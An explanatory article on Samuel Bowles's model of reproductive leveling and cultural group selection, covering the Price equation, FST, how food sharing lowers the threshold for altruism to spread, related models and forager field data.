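# Reproductive leveling and enforced sharing in models of cultural group selection

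## What leveling is and the problem it is meant to solve

Reproductive leveling is any practice that reduces differences in reproductive success among the members of a group. Examples include sharing a hunter's kill with the whole camp and allowing each man only one wife. In *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, the economist Bowles (2006) argued that such customs reduced the disadvantage of people who made sacrifices for their group. Competition between groups could then favor these people even though they did worse than their neighbors. His model is one of a family of formal models of how human cooperation evolved, in which people learn leveling customs from their group and those customs affect which behaviors can spread.

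### Losing inside every group

Altruism here means behavior that lowers the actor's own expected fitness (roughly, the number of offspring who survive to reproduce) and raises the average fitness of the actor's group, whatever the actor's motives. Some models count a payoff such as food instead of offspring. The anthropologist Boehm, in *The natural selection of altruistic traits*, similarly defines an altruistic gene as one that selection favors between groups and disfavors within them.

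A group, or deme, is a partly isolated subpopulation whose members mostly interact and reproduce with one another. In Bowles's model, each altruist performs an act that gives a benefit b to a randomly chosen member of the group, at a cost c to the altruist. The act might be giving a warning call or defending the camp against hostile neighbors. Non-altruists are as likely as anyone else to receive b but never bear c, so in a large group altruists do worse than non-altruists by c on average. Yet everyone is better off in a group with many altruists, as long as b is larger than c.

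Suppose two groups of equal size live along a river. Altruists make up 80 percent of the upstream group and 20 percent of the downstream group, so they are half of the total population. Over one generation, altruists in each group raise slightly fewer children than their neighbors do. Their share falls to 78 percent upstream and 18 percent downstream, or 48 percent overall. If nothing else happened, they would eventually disappear. Then a war or a long drought comes. The upstream group, which has more people willing to take risks for it, holds out. The downstream group does not, and upstream families settle its land. Altruists now make up 78 percent of the population at both sites, 28 points above their original overall share, even though their share fell within each group.

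Bowles uses "contest" to mean an event in which a group either survives and takes over another site or dies out. A contest can be a fight or an environmental shock in which the groups never meet. He also assumes that every site is already full, so a group of altruists cannot outgrow other groups on its own site, and altruism can spread only by helping a group gain territory.

The river example favors the altruists. The groups start out very different, the more altruistic one wins, and the contest comes after only one generation. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, points out that the more rounds of selection take place within groups for each round between them, the more the within-group losses dominate. At two points a generation, the altruists would lose about as much in fifteen generations without a contest as they gained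 from the upstream victory. The victory also leaves the two sites alike, so a second contest would achieve nothing until the groups differed again. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested in 1932 that this could happen when successful tribes grew and split, since chance would leave a few of the new tribes with very many altruists.

### The Price equation and FST

George Price published a general form of this bookkeeping in 1972. The Price equation is an identity that splits the change in a trait's frequency into a between-group part and a within-group part. In Bowles's notation, and for a population of constant size, it reads:

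Δp = var(p_j) β_G + E{var(p_ij)} β_i

Here p is the share of altruists in the whole population and Δp is its change over one generation. The first part is between-group selection, the change that comes from some groups growing, winning or surviving more than others. It is the product of var(p_j) and β_G. The share of altruists in group j is p_j, and its variance, var(p_j), measures how much groups differ in that share. The slope β_G measures how strongly a group's share of altruists affects the average fitness of its members.

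In the within-group part, p_ij is 1 if person i in group j is an altruist and 0 if not. Its variance is large in a mixed group and zero in a uniform one, and E{ } averages this variance over the groups. The slope β_i is the effect of being an altruist on a person's own fitness, and it is negative in the cases of interest. The average variance multiplied by β_i is within-group selection, the change that comes from differences in fitness between members of the same group.

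For the river groups, the variance between groups is 0.09. The group that doubles has 60 percentage points more altruists than the group that vanishes, so β_G is 2 divided by 0.6, or about 3.3, and the between-group part of the equation is +0.30. The variance within each group is 0.16. The altruists' share falls by two points within each group, which implies a β_i of −0.125 and a within-group part of −0.02. The two parts add up to +0.28, which matches the 28-point rise in the example.

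The equation is an identity, so it cannot by itself show that group competition caused anything. Frank notes that it holds for essentially any way of sorting individuals into groups, including groupings with no biological meaning. The empirical argument is about the sizes of the variances and the slopes.

FST, a ratio of those variances that recurs throughout the subject, is the share of variation in a trait or gene that lies between groups rather than within them. It equals var(p_j) / (var(p_j) + E{var(p_ij)}). Beheim and Bell (2024) explain in *Why cultural distance can promote* that when FST is near 0, any single group is about as varied as the whole population. When it is near 1, each group is almost uniform and nearly all the variation is between groups. For the river groups, FST is 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36.

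In *The Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions*, Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz (2002) interpret FST more concretely, as the difference between an altruist's probability of being paired with an altruist and a non-altruist's. Before the contest, the average altruist on the river lives in a group that is 68 percent altruist and the average non-altruist in one that is 32 percent altruist, so the difference is again 0.36. Altruists can make up for the fitness they lose by being altruistic only because they tend to live among other altruists.

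According to Beheim and Bell, FST works as a simple threshold for the spread of altruism when each act has a fixed cost and benefit, however many others do the same. But when the payoff depends on how common a behavior already is, as with driving on one side of the road, a high FST can help or hinder the spread of practices that benefit the group.

### Why groups tend to stay alike

Biologists long thought that in most species the between-group part was too small to matter, mainly because of migration. Suppose a tenth of each river group moves to the other group every generation, perhaps to marry. Without selection, the altruists' shares of the two groups go from 80 and 20 percent to 74 and 26 after one generation and about 60 and 40 after five. FST drops from 0.36 to roughly 0.04. Altruists are as common overall as before, but they have lost most of the advantage of living among other altruists.

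Random fluctuation in small groups has the opposite effect. The geneticist Sewall Wright guessed that the two forces would balance among human groups at an FST of about 0.02. With half the population altruistic, that corresponds to two groups at 57 and 43 percent. A victory for the more altruistic group would then add 7 points instead of 30, and its victory would be much less certain because the groups are so similar. Bowles collected genetic estimates from recent hunter-gatherers with a median of 0.076, well above Wright's guess. Handley and Mathew (2020) note in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* that critics consider this figure inflated. Even if it is right, the between-group share of variation remains modest, and some other process must also favor altruism.

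### What leveling changes

Leveling weakens selection against altruists within a group by shrinking the payoff gaps between members. With food sharing, let the sharing rate t be the fraction of each member's payoff that the group pools and divides equally. Suppose an altruist brings home 8 baskets of food and a neighbor brings home 10, and the two pool half. The pool holds 9 baskets and each takes back 4.5, which leaves the altruist with 8.5 and the neighbor with 9.5. The gap has fallen from 2 baskets to 1. In general, sharing multiplies payoff gaps by (1 − t).

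If more food means more children, altruists on the river who live under such a rule lose about one point a generation instead of two. It would then take thirty generations without a contest to cancel the gain from one victory, instead of fifteen. In Bowles's model, this effect becomes a condition on how much groups must differ from one another for altruism to spread at a given sharing rate.

His list of leveling practices also includes monogamy, consensus decision-making, information sharing and collective restraint of would-be bullies. These are harder to express as a single rate, but they plausibly work in the same direction. Under monogamy, a man with more food or standing than others cannot use it to gain several wives. A band that decides by consensus and jointly restrains its most domineering members gives the strong fewer chances to arrange matters for their own benefit. These practices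 narrow differences in reproduction whatever their source, which helps altruists because, by definition, their altruism puts them at a reproductive disadvantage within the group.

Besides leveling, Bowles and colleagues model another custom that weakens within-group selection. This is segmentation, a tendency for similar members of a group to interact with each other more often than they would by chance. If segmentation causes a fraction s of interactions to be with one's own type, the altruist's shortfall drops from c to c − sb, because altruists receive more of each other's help. With sharing as well, the shortfall becomes (1 − t)(c − sb). The two customs are partial substitutes, since the more a group has of one, the less the other adds.

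Leveling can matter over many generations only if a group maintains it, so the models treat it as an institution, a practice that nearly everyone in a group follows because following it is the best response when others do. A hunter who keeps all his meat in a camp of sharers may face ostracism, which can harm him more than the extra meat helps him. Newcomers and children adopt the practice for the same reason, even if they have no particular preference for conformity. Bowles and colleagues can therefore treat sharing as a property of the whole group that spreads into new territory when the group wins and disappears when it loses.

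### Where the idea came from

In *The Descent of Man* (2nd ed., 1874), Darwin wrote that a tribe with many courageous, sympathetic and faithful members would conquer a tribe without them. But he doubted that such people would raise more children than their selfish neighbors in the same tribe, because the man ready to die for his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature." To explain how these virtues could still arise, he suggested that people learn to help others in the expectation of help in return, and that they care intensely about praise and blame. He did not propose that tribal customs might reduce the difference in number of offspring.

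Bowles and colleagues credit two papers from 1982 with first applying that idea to human evolution. One was by Boehm. In the other, *Warfare, Man's Indoctrinability and Group Selection*, the ethologist Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1982) argued that human bonds hold groups together so tightly that they could act as units of selection. Its closing pages, reprinted in Italian in Janigro (2022), *Guerre contro il futuro*, focus on heroic self-sacrifice in war and an ethic of sharing that people extended from the family to members of distant groups. He emphasizes loyalty and indoctrination more than equal reproduction. Boehm's version is closer to the later models. In *Impact of the Human Egalitarian Syndrome on Darwinian Selection Mechanics*, Boehm (1997) argued that the egalitarianism of foraging bands reduced rivalry among males and so reduced the variation on which selection within the band could act.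 He thought consensus also made bands differ more from each other, because whole bands carried out their decisions together.

The biologist Alexander (1987), in *The Biology of Moral Systems*, discussed the largest human societies under the heading "reproductive opportunity leveling." His examples were socially imposed monogamy, graduated income taxes, the vote, elected office and universal education. He compared these institutions with cell division, which usually gives every gene in a body the same chance of transmission, and with insect colonies whose workers all reproduce through the same queen's offspring. In both cases, he argued, the genes or workers have little left to compete over.

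Alexander's cooperators further their own reproductive interests through reciprocity and reputation, and leveling holds them together against outside threats. Bowles's altruists, by contrast, have lower fitness than their neighbors, and leveling only reduces this disadvantage. Alexander's evidence was little more than a correlation between imposed monogamy and large, cohesive nations, and he wrote that nobody yet knew how monogamy becomes the rule.

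### Inherited altruism and learned altruism

In Bowles's 2006 model, and in his earlier work with Choi and Hopfensitz, people inherit a disposition to altruism genetically and learn leveling customs from those around them. These customs affect whether a gene for altruism spreads or disappears. Bowles said that his results do not imply that such a gene exists.

Altruism may itself be learned, in which case it can spread by cultural group selection. This is the spread of learned practices because groups that have them outcompete, outlast or are copied by other groups. Migration reduces cultural differences between groups less than genetic ones, because people who move can take up their new neighbors' habits but not their genes. Handley and Mathew measured 49 social norms among four herding peoples of northern Kenya and found FST values of 0.087 to 0.215 between the peoples, about ten times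 the genetic values they consider relevant.

A learned norm of cooperation may not be altruistic in the strict sense. Among the Turkana, one of the four peoples, age mates beat and fine warriors who show cowardice on a raid, so fighting bravely can be the better choice for the individual too. The more punishment has already reduced the disadvantage of cooperating, the less of it remains for leveling to reduce.

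## How sharing payoffs lowers the bar for altruism

In the 2006 model, altruism spreads if groups differ from one another by more than a certain amount, and sharing reduces that amount. Bowles derives this condition by calculating the two slopes in the Price equation, β_G for the group and β_i for the individual, and sharing affects only β_i.

### What altruists do for their group

Everyone starts with a payoff of 1, measured in offspring who survive to reproduce. When two altruists interact, each bears a cost c and receives a benefit b, ending with 1 + b − c. When an altruist meets a non-altruist, the altruist gets 1 − c and the non-altruist gets 1 + b. Two non-altruists get 1 each. Reproduction is asexual, so children behave as their parent did.

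In every generation, each group faces a contest with probability k. It survives with probability λ, doubling in size and splitting into two groups of the usual size. If a group's current size is 1 and failure reduces it to 0, its expected size in the next generation is

1 − k + 2kλ

Altruists raise λ. Bowles writes λA for the rate at which a group's chance of survival rises with its share of altruists. He keeps this rate constant, so λA is also the difference in survival between a group consisting only of altruists and a group with none. The effect of altruists on their group is then

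β_G = 2kλA

If k is 1/7 and λA is 1/2, a group of altruists survives three contests in four and a group with no altruists survives one in four. Their expected sizes are 1.07 and 0.93, which makes β_G about 0.14. β_G was 3.3 in the river example because the contest was certain to happen and the more altruistic group was certain to win. The benefit b does not appear in β_G, because every site is full.

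Bowles had no way to estimate λA from data, so he tried 1/2 and 1. At 1, a group of altruists always survives and a group without any always fails. He considers 1/2 a modest assumption. If only altruists fight, and the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two groups' shares of altruists, a value of 1/2 means that a group in which everyone fights still loses one time in four to a group of the same size in which only half do. With the simple weapons of the Pleistocene, a two-to-one advantage in fighters probably counted for more than that. The argument is less persuasive for droughts and other environmental shocks, which the model also treats as contests, because surviving a drought may have depended mostly on where a group lived.

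### What altruism costs after sharing

A person who switches from non-altruist to altruist loses c. Two small gains offset the loss. The help goes to a random member of the group, so in a group of n people the altruist has a 1/n chance of receiving b. The switch also makes the group slightly more likely to survive a contest, which is worth 2kλA/n to each member. Without sharing,

β_i = −c + b/n + 2kλA/n

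Sharing at rate t reduces the direct loss from c to (1 − t)c, as in the example of the food baskets, and leaves the two small gains as they were:

β_i = −(1 − t)c + b/n + 2kλA/n

With c = 0.03, b = 0.05 and n = 32, β_i is −0.024 without sharing and −0.004 when members pool two-thirds of their payoffs.

Altruism spreads if the between-group part of the Price equation outweighs the within-group part. Bowles puts both slopes into the equation and uses the fact that the variance between groups divided by the average variance within them equals FST/(1 − FST). The condition becomes

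FST/(1 − FST) > [(1 − t)c − b/n]/(2kλA) − 1/n

In very large groups the terms with n vanish, leaving

FST/(1 − FST) > (1 − t)c/(2kλA)

The right side is the altruist's remaining cost divided by the benefit to the group.

### Which costs can spread

Bowles treats his median FST of 0.076 as typical and sets k at 1/7 based on records of war. The left side of the condition is then 0.076/0.924, or 0.082. For groups of 32 with b = 0.05 and λA = 1/2, altruism spreads as long as (1 − t)c is below 0.0178. Without sharing (t = 0), selection favors only forms of altruism that reduce a person's expected offspring by less than about 1.8 percent. The table gives the highest c at which altruism can spread for other sharing rates, group sizes and values of λA.

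| Sharing rate t | 32 people, λA = 1/2 | Very large group, λA = 1/2 | 32 people, λA = 1 | Very large group, λA = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| 1/3 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| 2/3 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.102 | 0.071 |

Sharing divides the cost by the same factor in every column. Pooling a third of all payoffs raises the limit by 50%, and pooling two-thirds triples it. The limit rises faster as sharing increases, and at t = 0.9 it would be ten times as high as without sharing.

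Bowles concluded that altruism was likely to spread with appreciable leveling and unlikely to spread without it. In the first column, this holds only for costs between 0.018 and 0.053. At lower costs altruism spreads without any sharing, and at higher costs it fails even at t = 2/3. Nobody has measured the cost of an altruistic gene in humans. For comparison, Bowles cites laboratory studies of fruit flies, bacteria and yeast in which mutations typically changed fitness by 2 percent or less, though some estimates from the wild are much larger.

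Sharing also makes the result less dependent on the guess about λA. For altruism that lowers the altruist's payoff by 0.02 before sharing, Bowles calculates that a λA of 0.28 is enough in very large groups when t = 0.66. A group of altruists would then survive 64 percent of contests, and a group with no altruists 36 percent. If nobody shared, the two figures would have to be about 93 and 7 percent by the same formula.

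The extra room for altruism in groups of 32 is doubtful, for a reason Bowles does not discuss. Altruists and non-altruists in the same group gain equally if the group survives and are equally likely to receive help, so the fitness gap between them is (1 − t)c, which does not depend on n. Terms in n appear in β_i because Bowles asks what happens when one person switches type, which also changes the group's share of altruists. The between-group part of the equation already counts that change. Unless the genetic estimates of FST leave out the chance differences that arise in small groups, the figures for very large groups should also apply to groups of 32. At λA = 1/2 and t = 2/3, the limit would then be 0.035 instead of 0.053.

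The highest cost at which altruism can spread also depends heavily on FST. Bowles's 13 estimates of FST range from 0.007, among neighboring !Kung bands in southern Africa, to 0.170, among native Siberian populations. At the !Kung value, in very large groups and with λA at 1/2, the highest cost is 0.001 without sharing and 0.003 at t = 2/3. Sharing multiplies the advantage that group differences provide but cannot replace those differences.

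### How long altruists last between contests

Sharing also slows the decline of altruists while a group waits for its next contest. Bowles gives the change in a group's share of altruists over one generation as

Δp_j = −p_j(1 − p_j)(1 − t)c

At c = 0.03 and without sharing, altruists fall from 90 to 10 percent of a group in about 150 generations, or 3,700 years if a generation lasts 25 years. With sharing at t = 2/3, the same fall takes three times as long, roughly 11,000 years.

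The decline is slowest when nearly everyone is an altruist, because there are few non-altruists to exploit them. With the same cost and no sharing, a group with 50 percent altruists loses 0.75 percentage points per generation, while a group with 90 percent loses 0.27. Falling from 99 to 90 percent takes about 80 generations. A burst of conflict that left a few groups with a very high proportion of altruists could therefore have effects that last through a long peace.

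Selection acts against an altruistic gene in every group, but its uneven pace can make the groups differ more for a time. This bears on the objection that FST estimates from ordinary genes can't be used for an altruistic gene because selection should make the groups more alike. If one group is 90 percent altruist and another 50 percent, the second loses altruists almost three times as fast, so the gap between them grows. Bowles simulated nine groups from a range of starting points. In most cases FST rose for tens of generations, and under moderate selection sometimes for more than a hundred, before it fell. The simulations left out migration, so they show only that selection need not erase group differences quickly.

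### Hamilton's rule and other models of group competition

Under Hamilton's rule, the central result of kin selection theory, helping a relative spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness of the two individuals. Bowles's condition has a similar form, and both set a minimum for how much more often than chance altruism must benefit other altruists. In families, altruism benefits other altruists more often than chance because relatives share genes by descent, and in Bowles's model only because some groups contain more altruists than others.

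Without leveling, the condition for very large groups is the same as one that the geneticist Kenichi Aoki published in 1982. In Aoki's model of group extinction, altruism spreads if FST > s/(s + K), where s is the cost of altruism and K the intensity of group selection. Replacing s with c and K with 2kλA gives Bowles's formula. Aoki derived it differently, by following how the variances within and between groups change over time. Bowles added the factor (1 − t) and a set of empirical values.

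Group competition without extinction is much less favorable to altruism. In a 1990 model by A. R. Rogers, sites have room to spare, and groups with many altruists raise more children and send the surplus elsewhere. The effect of altruists on their group is then the benefit minus the cost, b − c, and Bowles shows that the condition for altruism to spread reduces to FST > c/b, which is Hamilton's rule with FST as relatedness. At an FST of 0.076, the benefit must be more than 13 times the cost. In ten of Bowles's 13 cases it must be more than ten times the cost, and among the !Kung more than 140 times.

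With b = 0.05, emigration favors altruism only at costs below 0.004, while extinction allows 0.012 even in very large groups. Extinction allows a higher cost because a group that wins a contest doubles, whereas mutual help is worth only 5 percent of a person's offspring. Bowles also combined the two processes. Without sharing, letting groups in the combined model export their entire surplus raises the limit only from 0.012 to about 0.014, so his assumption that every site is full makes little difference at these values. Sharing would also help altruists under emigration alone, where pooling two-thirds of all payoffs would lower the required ratio of benefit to cost from 13 to about 5.

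Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, describes the suppression of competition in terms of correlation. He considers a group that lives off a common resource such as a forest. Members who compete harder get a larger share but leave less for everyone. If r is the correlation between one member's competitiveness and the group's average, selection leads to a competitiveness of 1 − r. Frank then lets members pay for policing that distributes a fraction a of the resource evenly. The effective correlation in competitive success becomes

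a + (1 − a)r

because nobody can compete over the fraction a, and the original correlation still governs the rest. With a = 2/3 and r = 0.076, the result is 0.69.

Sharing ties the payoffs of group members together without moving altruists into different groups from non-altruists, so it would be a mistake to use 0.69 as the FST in Bowles's condition. If every group had the same proportion of altruists, FST would be 0 and victories would not favor altruism at any sharing rate. Rearranging the condition shows that sharing at t = 2/3 helps altruists as much as raising FST from 0.076 to 0.20 would. This is a large effect, since 0.20 is higher than any of the 13 estimates, but it is far below 0.69.

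In Frank's model, policing also favors people who are more competitive by disposition, because it limits the damage their competitiveness does. Bowles's model can't produce this result because it has only two fixed types. With r = 1/2 and no policing, competitiveness settles at 0.5. If policing covers half the resource, it rises to 0.67, although only half of that is expressed in behavior. Leveling could therefore make people behave less selfishly while favoring more selfish inclinations.

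### Group selection or kin selection?

Biologists disagree about whether a process like Bowles's is group selection or kin selection under another name. Both approaches can lead to the same condition. *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (Lehmann 2011) models war with the methods of kin selection. In the model, bravery lowers a person's chance of surviving to reproduce but raises the group's chance of winning. Relatedness is the probability that two members of a group carry copies of the same ancestral gene. When war comes after young adults have moved between groups, Lehmann's condition agrees with Bowles's for very large groups without leveling.

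The kin approach makes it easier to ask where relatedness comes from. Bowles takes FST from genetic data and holds it fixed, even when he lets group size grow without limit. Lehmann derives relatedness from migration, group size and war itself, so he can ask whether bravery survives in large groups. Bravery does not survive in them if the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, but it can evolve in groups of any size if the chance depends on the difference, so that a small advantage in a large force can be decisive. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* raises the possibility that war also changes relatedness through its effect on who mates with whom, which a fixed FST leaves out.

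Researchers disagree about whether matching formulas settle the argument. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of group and multilevel selection, 68 of which discussed whether the approaches are equivalent. In 39 of these, the answer depended on the case. Another 14 accepted that the mathematics was equivalent but held that the explanations differed, 12 affirmed equivalence without that qualification, and 3 rejected it. Martins and Nomura stress that dividing a change into between-group and within-group parts does not by itself reveal the level at which selection acts. In Bowles's model, though, groups die out and others split to replace them, so "group selection" is a reasonable name for the process, even if a calculation based on relatedness gives the same threshold.

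Some critics of group selection raise a different, empirical objection. The psychologist Michael Price (not the Price of the Price equation) reviewed *A Cooperative Species*, the 2011 book in which Bowles and the economist Herbert Gintis developed this work. His review, *Group Selection Theories are Now More Sophisticated, but are They More Predictive?* (2012), argued that people who contribute to their group usually gain by it, because they receive help in return, earn status and attract better partners. They also monitor and punish free riders, and they free ride themselves when they can get away with it. Theories of individual advantage predicted much of this behavior, and Price saw no additional predictions from group selection.

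Efferson (2012), in *Two Book Reviews of A Cooperative Species*, takes a more favorable view. He points to experiments in which people behave altruistically toward anonymous strangers they will never meet again. Price responds that human minds did not evolve in settings where anonymity was guaranteed, so participants may act as though their reputation were at stake. Efferson answers that participants distinguish one-time encounters from repeated ones. He adds that every serious theory of altruism works under some conditions, and he credits Bowles and Gintis with trying to establish which conditions held in the Pleistocene.

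This disagreement matters more to the model than the choice between kin and group accounting, because it concerns the sign of c. If brave or generous people gained enough status to have more children than their neighbors, their behavior would not be altruism as Bowles defines it, and it would spread without group competition. Although neither reviewer points this out, sharing would then slow its spread, because the factor (1 − t) shrinks an advantage just as it shrinks a disadvantage.

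### Can shared food make up for a death in battle?

The least secure step in the model is applying a single rate t to every kind of cost. Bowles's values of 1/3 and 2/3 are based on how much of their food hunter-gatherers give to people outside the immediate family. But the payoffs the model pools are surviving offspring. Food is only one of the things that determine how many children a person raises, and a group cannot redistribute the others the same way.

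Sharing does little to offset the losses from some kinds of altruism. A woman who spends a morning helping a neighbor build a shelter gathers less food that day, but if the camp pools two-thirds of its food, she makes up two-thirds of the loss. If a man dies defending the camp, no amount of sharing among the survivors can make up for the children he would otherwise have had.

Bowles does not separate the part of the cost that consists of goods the group shares, such as food, from the rest. If that part is a fraction φ of the cost, and sharing reduces only that part, the altruist's remaining shortfall is (1 − φt)c instead of (1 − t)c. For groups of 32 with λA = 1/2 and t = 2/3, the highest cost at which altruism can spread is 0.053 when φ is 1, 0.027 when φ is 1/2, and 0.018 when φ is 0, which is the same as with no sharing.

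Fighting is probably among the behaviors with the lowest φ. But Bowles bases k on records of war and defends his values of λA by imagining that altruists fight and others do not. The model therefore combines the group benefits of fighting with a sharing rate that applies mainly to losses of food. That rate would fit well for altruism such as feeding others through a drought, but the estimates of k and λA would then need support from evidence about droughts.

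The costs of fighting may also be high. Bowles estimates that war caused 13 to 15 percent of deaths among foragers. If willingness to fight raised a person's risk of dying before having children by five percentage points, c would be 0.05. With φ at 0, altruism could not then spread at the typical FST even if λA were 1. It would need an FST of about 0.12, which only two of the 13 estimates exceed. The real cost could be lower, because staying out of battle may have offered limited protection from raiders, and some fighters die after raising most of their children.

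Leveling can still recover part of the loss. A camp that shares food helps feed a dead man's children, who might otherwise starve. Rules against taking several wives limit what the men who stayed home can gain from his death. Both effects make φ, or its equivalent for other kinds of leveling, greater than zero, but neither is a reason to expect the value of 1 implicit in the model.

Another possible defense is that fighters lose fitness only when there is a fight. In the model, altruists lose c in every generation, although a contest occurs only once in seven generations. Lehmann notes that if bravery reduces fitness only during a contest, the probability of a contest cancels out of the condition for altruism to spread. With the typical FST, very large groups and λA = 1/2, altruism could then spread without any sharing as long as fighting reduced expected offspring by less than 8 percent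 per contest. Leveling would then be unnecessary for many kinds of bravery.

But the contest every seven generations is Bowles's simplification of frequent small conflicts, which left winning groups about 30 percentage points larger than losing groups at the end of each generation, relative to their original size. If people fought in every generation, altruists also risked their lives each time, and each round of fighting brought their group only about a seventh of the gain from a decisive victory. Without sharing, altruism can then spread only if its cost is no more than about 0.012 per generation, as in the original calculation.

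## What field data say about sharing, genetic differences and war

Bowles took his values for the sharing rate t from records of who eats what in forager camps. When the Ache of Paraguay go on foraging trips, 50 to 90 percent of the food, depending on its type, goes to people other than the person who obtained it and that person's spouse, parents and children. Weighted by calories, the average is 77 percent. The average was 76 percent in unpublished data that the anthropologist Michael Gurven supplied on the Aka of central Africa and four South American peoples, including the Ache. Bowles suspected that researchers collect such data mostly where people share a lot, so he lowered his main value of t to 0.66 and used 0.33 as an alternative.

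The fraction of food that leaves the family is somewhat lower than t. Suppose a band of 20 pools all its food and divides it equally, so that t is 1. A family of four then eats a fifth of what it brought in, and only 80 percent leaves the family. By this reasoning, the Ache pool nearly all their food, and Bowles's value of 0.66 for t is conservative.

But this reasoning assumes that everyone gets an equal share of the pool. If each family instead received food in proportion to what it gave, 77 percent of the food could change hands without narrowing any gap between families, and t would be 0. Real sharing falls between these two cases. In *Competition for Cooperation*, Chaudhary, Salali and colleagues (2016) note that food transfers among foragers favor kin, people who give in return and people who work hard at foraging.

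### Equal food without equal reproduction

The model pools a payoff measured in surviving offspring. Even equal shares of food would not equalize that payoff, because some people marry earlier, have more partners or are healthier. Bowles acknowledged that the effects of most forms of leveling cannot be estimated, so he used food sharing, for which numbers exist.

If sharing food equalizes reproduction, a man's status should matter less for how many children he has among foragers than among farmers. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, tested this by pooling 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. Their measures of status included strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence, and their measures of reproductive success included marriages, births and surviving children. The average correlation between status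 and reproductive success was 0.19. Among foragers it was 0.18, almost the same as among people who tend garden plots (0.17) or practice more intensive agriculture (0.18). The correlation was higher among herders (0.29), but the difference was not statistically significant.

A correlation of 0.18 is weak, with status accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in men's reproductive success. The link between a male's rank and his mating success is much stronger in other primates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi put it at 0.80 on a transformed scale, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. Humans therefore seem to be leveled compared with other primates, but foragers, who depend most on sharing food, do not seem to be more leveled than other humans.

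However, correlations cannot measure t directly. If a camp halved every difference in number of children, the correlation between men's status and their number of children would stay the same. Foragers could therefore have smaller differences in reproduction than farmers and still show the same correlation. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* makes this less likely, because it reports that in 90 human populations, the overall inequality in reproduction also varied little with how people got their food.

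Chaudhary and colleagues studied the Mbendjele BaYaka, Congo Basin hunter-gatherers who share food and have no formal ranks, in three camps in the Republic of Congo. Each of 97 adults privately decided which other adults in the camp should receive three sticks of honey. Some people, especially some men, received far more than others. People who received more honey also got food from more campmates in daily life and had a higher body mass index. Women who received more honey had more children for their age.

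Chaudhary and colleagues call the link with fertility preliminary. The data come from 49 women and compare popularity at one moment with births over many years. The number of dependent children a woman had at home did not significantly predict how much honey she received, which does not support the alternative explanation that campmates gave honey to mothers because they had more children to feed. *Polygyny without wealth* reports that popularity in such games also predicts which BaYaka men have more than one wife, although nobody in these camps accumulates wealth.

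These findings suggest that food sharing among the BaYaka is widespread but uneven, and that the people who benefit most from it may also have more children. If generosity makes people popular, the findings also support Michael Price's objection that helping the group usually benefits the helper. Chaudhary and colleagues accept that selection between groups remains possible, but argue that competition for partners within groups may have been just as fundamental.

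Reproduction can also be unequal even when men receive similar amounts of food from others. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who both forage and farm, *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that high-status men receive no more food from others than their peers do, but have more children within marriage and more affairs. Men whom others respect for their skill or character also marry women who begin having children earlier. This appears to be the main way their status increases their reproduction, and rules for dividing meat would not change it.

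If food accounts for half of the altruist's reproductive disadvantage (φ = 1/2), pooling two-thirds of all food reduces that disadvantage by only a third (t = 0.33). Bowles's alternative value of t may therefore be a better guess than his main one, but nobody has measured φ.

### Were Pleistocene bands egalitarian?

Bowles's values for sharing come from people who lived in the twentieth century, and he applied them to the late Pleistocene and early Holocene, from about 150,000 to 10,000 years ago. In a later paper, *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) justifies using recent foragers without chiefs or states as a model on the grounds that archaeologists have found no evidence of lasting economic and political differences between families before about 24,000 years ago.

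Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, dispute the common view that people in that period lived in small, mobile and fairly egalitarian bands. They reviewed ethnographic and archaeological findings from 34 regions and concluded that non-agricultural societies have been much more varied than this view suggests. Even foragers whom researchers usually describe as mobile and egalitarian differ considerably from one another. Singh and Glowacki propose that human groups had diverse histories and no single typical form of society.

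This weakens the case for a t of 0.66 everywhere, but diversity alone does not refute Bowles's argument. He noted that a few of the many groups in the late Pleistocene could have started the spread of altruism, and those few might have shared. But altruists would lose the protection of sharing if their descendants moved into societies that did not share. Chance differences between groups would also be smaller if the groups were large and settled, which would probably lower FST.

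*Farewell to the 'childhood of man'* proposes that Ice Age hunter-gatherers deliberately alternated between hierarchical and egalitarian arrangements as the seasons changed. Archaeologists often interpret finds from the period as signs of rank, which seasonal hierarchy would explain even if people were equals for much of the year. In Bowles's model, the altruist's loss depends linearly on t, the share of payoffs pooled, so only the average t matters. A people who pooled two-thirds of their payoffs for half the year and nothing for the other half would have an effective t of one-third.

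### How different were neighboring groups?

Bowles's second input is FST. His 13 estimates of it rest mostly on genetic material that field workers collected before the mid-1970s. The estimates measure slightly different things, because they compare groups at different levels. Among the Aka, for example, FST is 0.042 between villages of the same regional group, 0.057 between the regional groups, and 0.097 between villages drawn from the whole population.

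Which of these is relevant depends on who fought whom. With t = 2/3, λA = 1/2 and very large groups, altruism can spread among the Aka at a cost of up to 0.019 if the contests are between villages of the same regional group, or up to 0.046 if they are between villages anywhere in the population. Bowles favors comparisons between different peoples because he thinks most prehistoric wars were between them.

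The 13 estimates are not all independent. Bowles computed the 0.097 for the Aka from the other two Aka figures, and he computed one of the three southern African figures in the same way. Several estimates are also imprecise. The estimate of 0.042 has a standard error of 0.041, and a southern African estimate of 0.075 has one of 0.067. The highest value, 0.170 for native Siberians, was converted from a value of 0.45 on a different genetic measure, and the conversion assumes that migration and genetic drift had reached a balance. In 2009 Bowles used a revised set of 18 estimates that excluded populations living too far apart to have interacted, and the median barely changed, to 0.075.

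Bowles thought the true figure for genetic differences between early human groups might be higher. Large swings in climate would have wiped out groups and let small bands settle the empty sites, and small founding groups differ more by chance. Relatives also tend to stay together when a group splits. In two splits of Yanomamo villages in the Amazon, this had the same effect on genetic differences as cutting the village to a quarter of its size.

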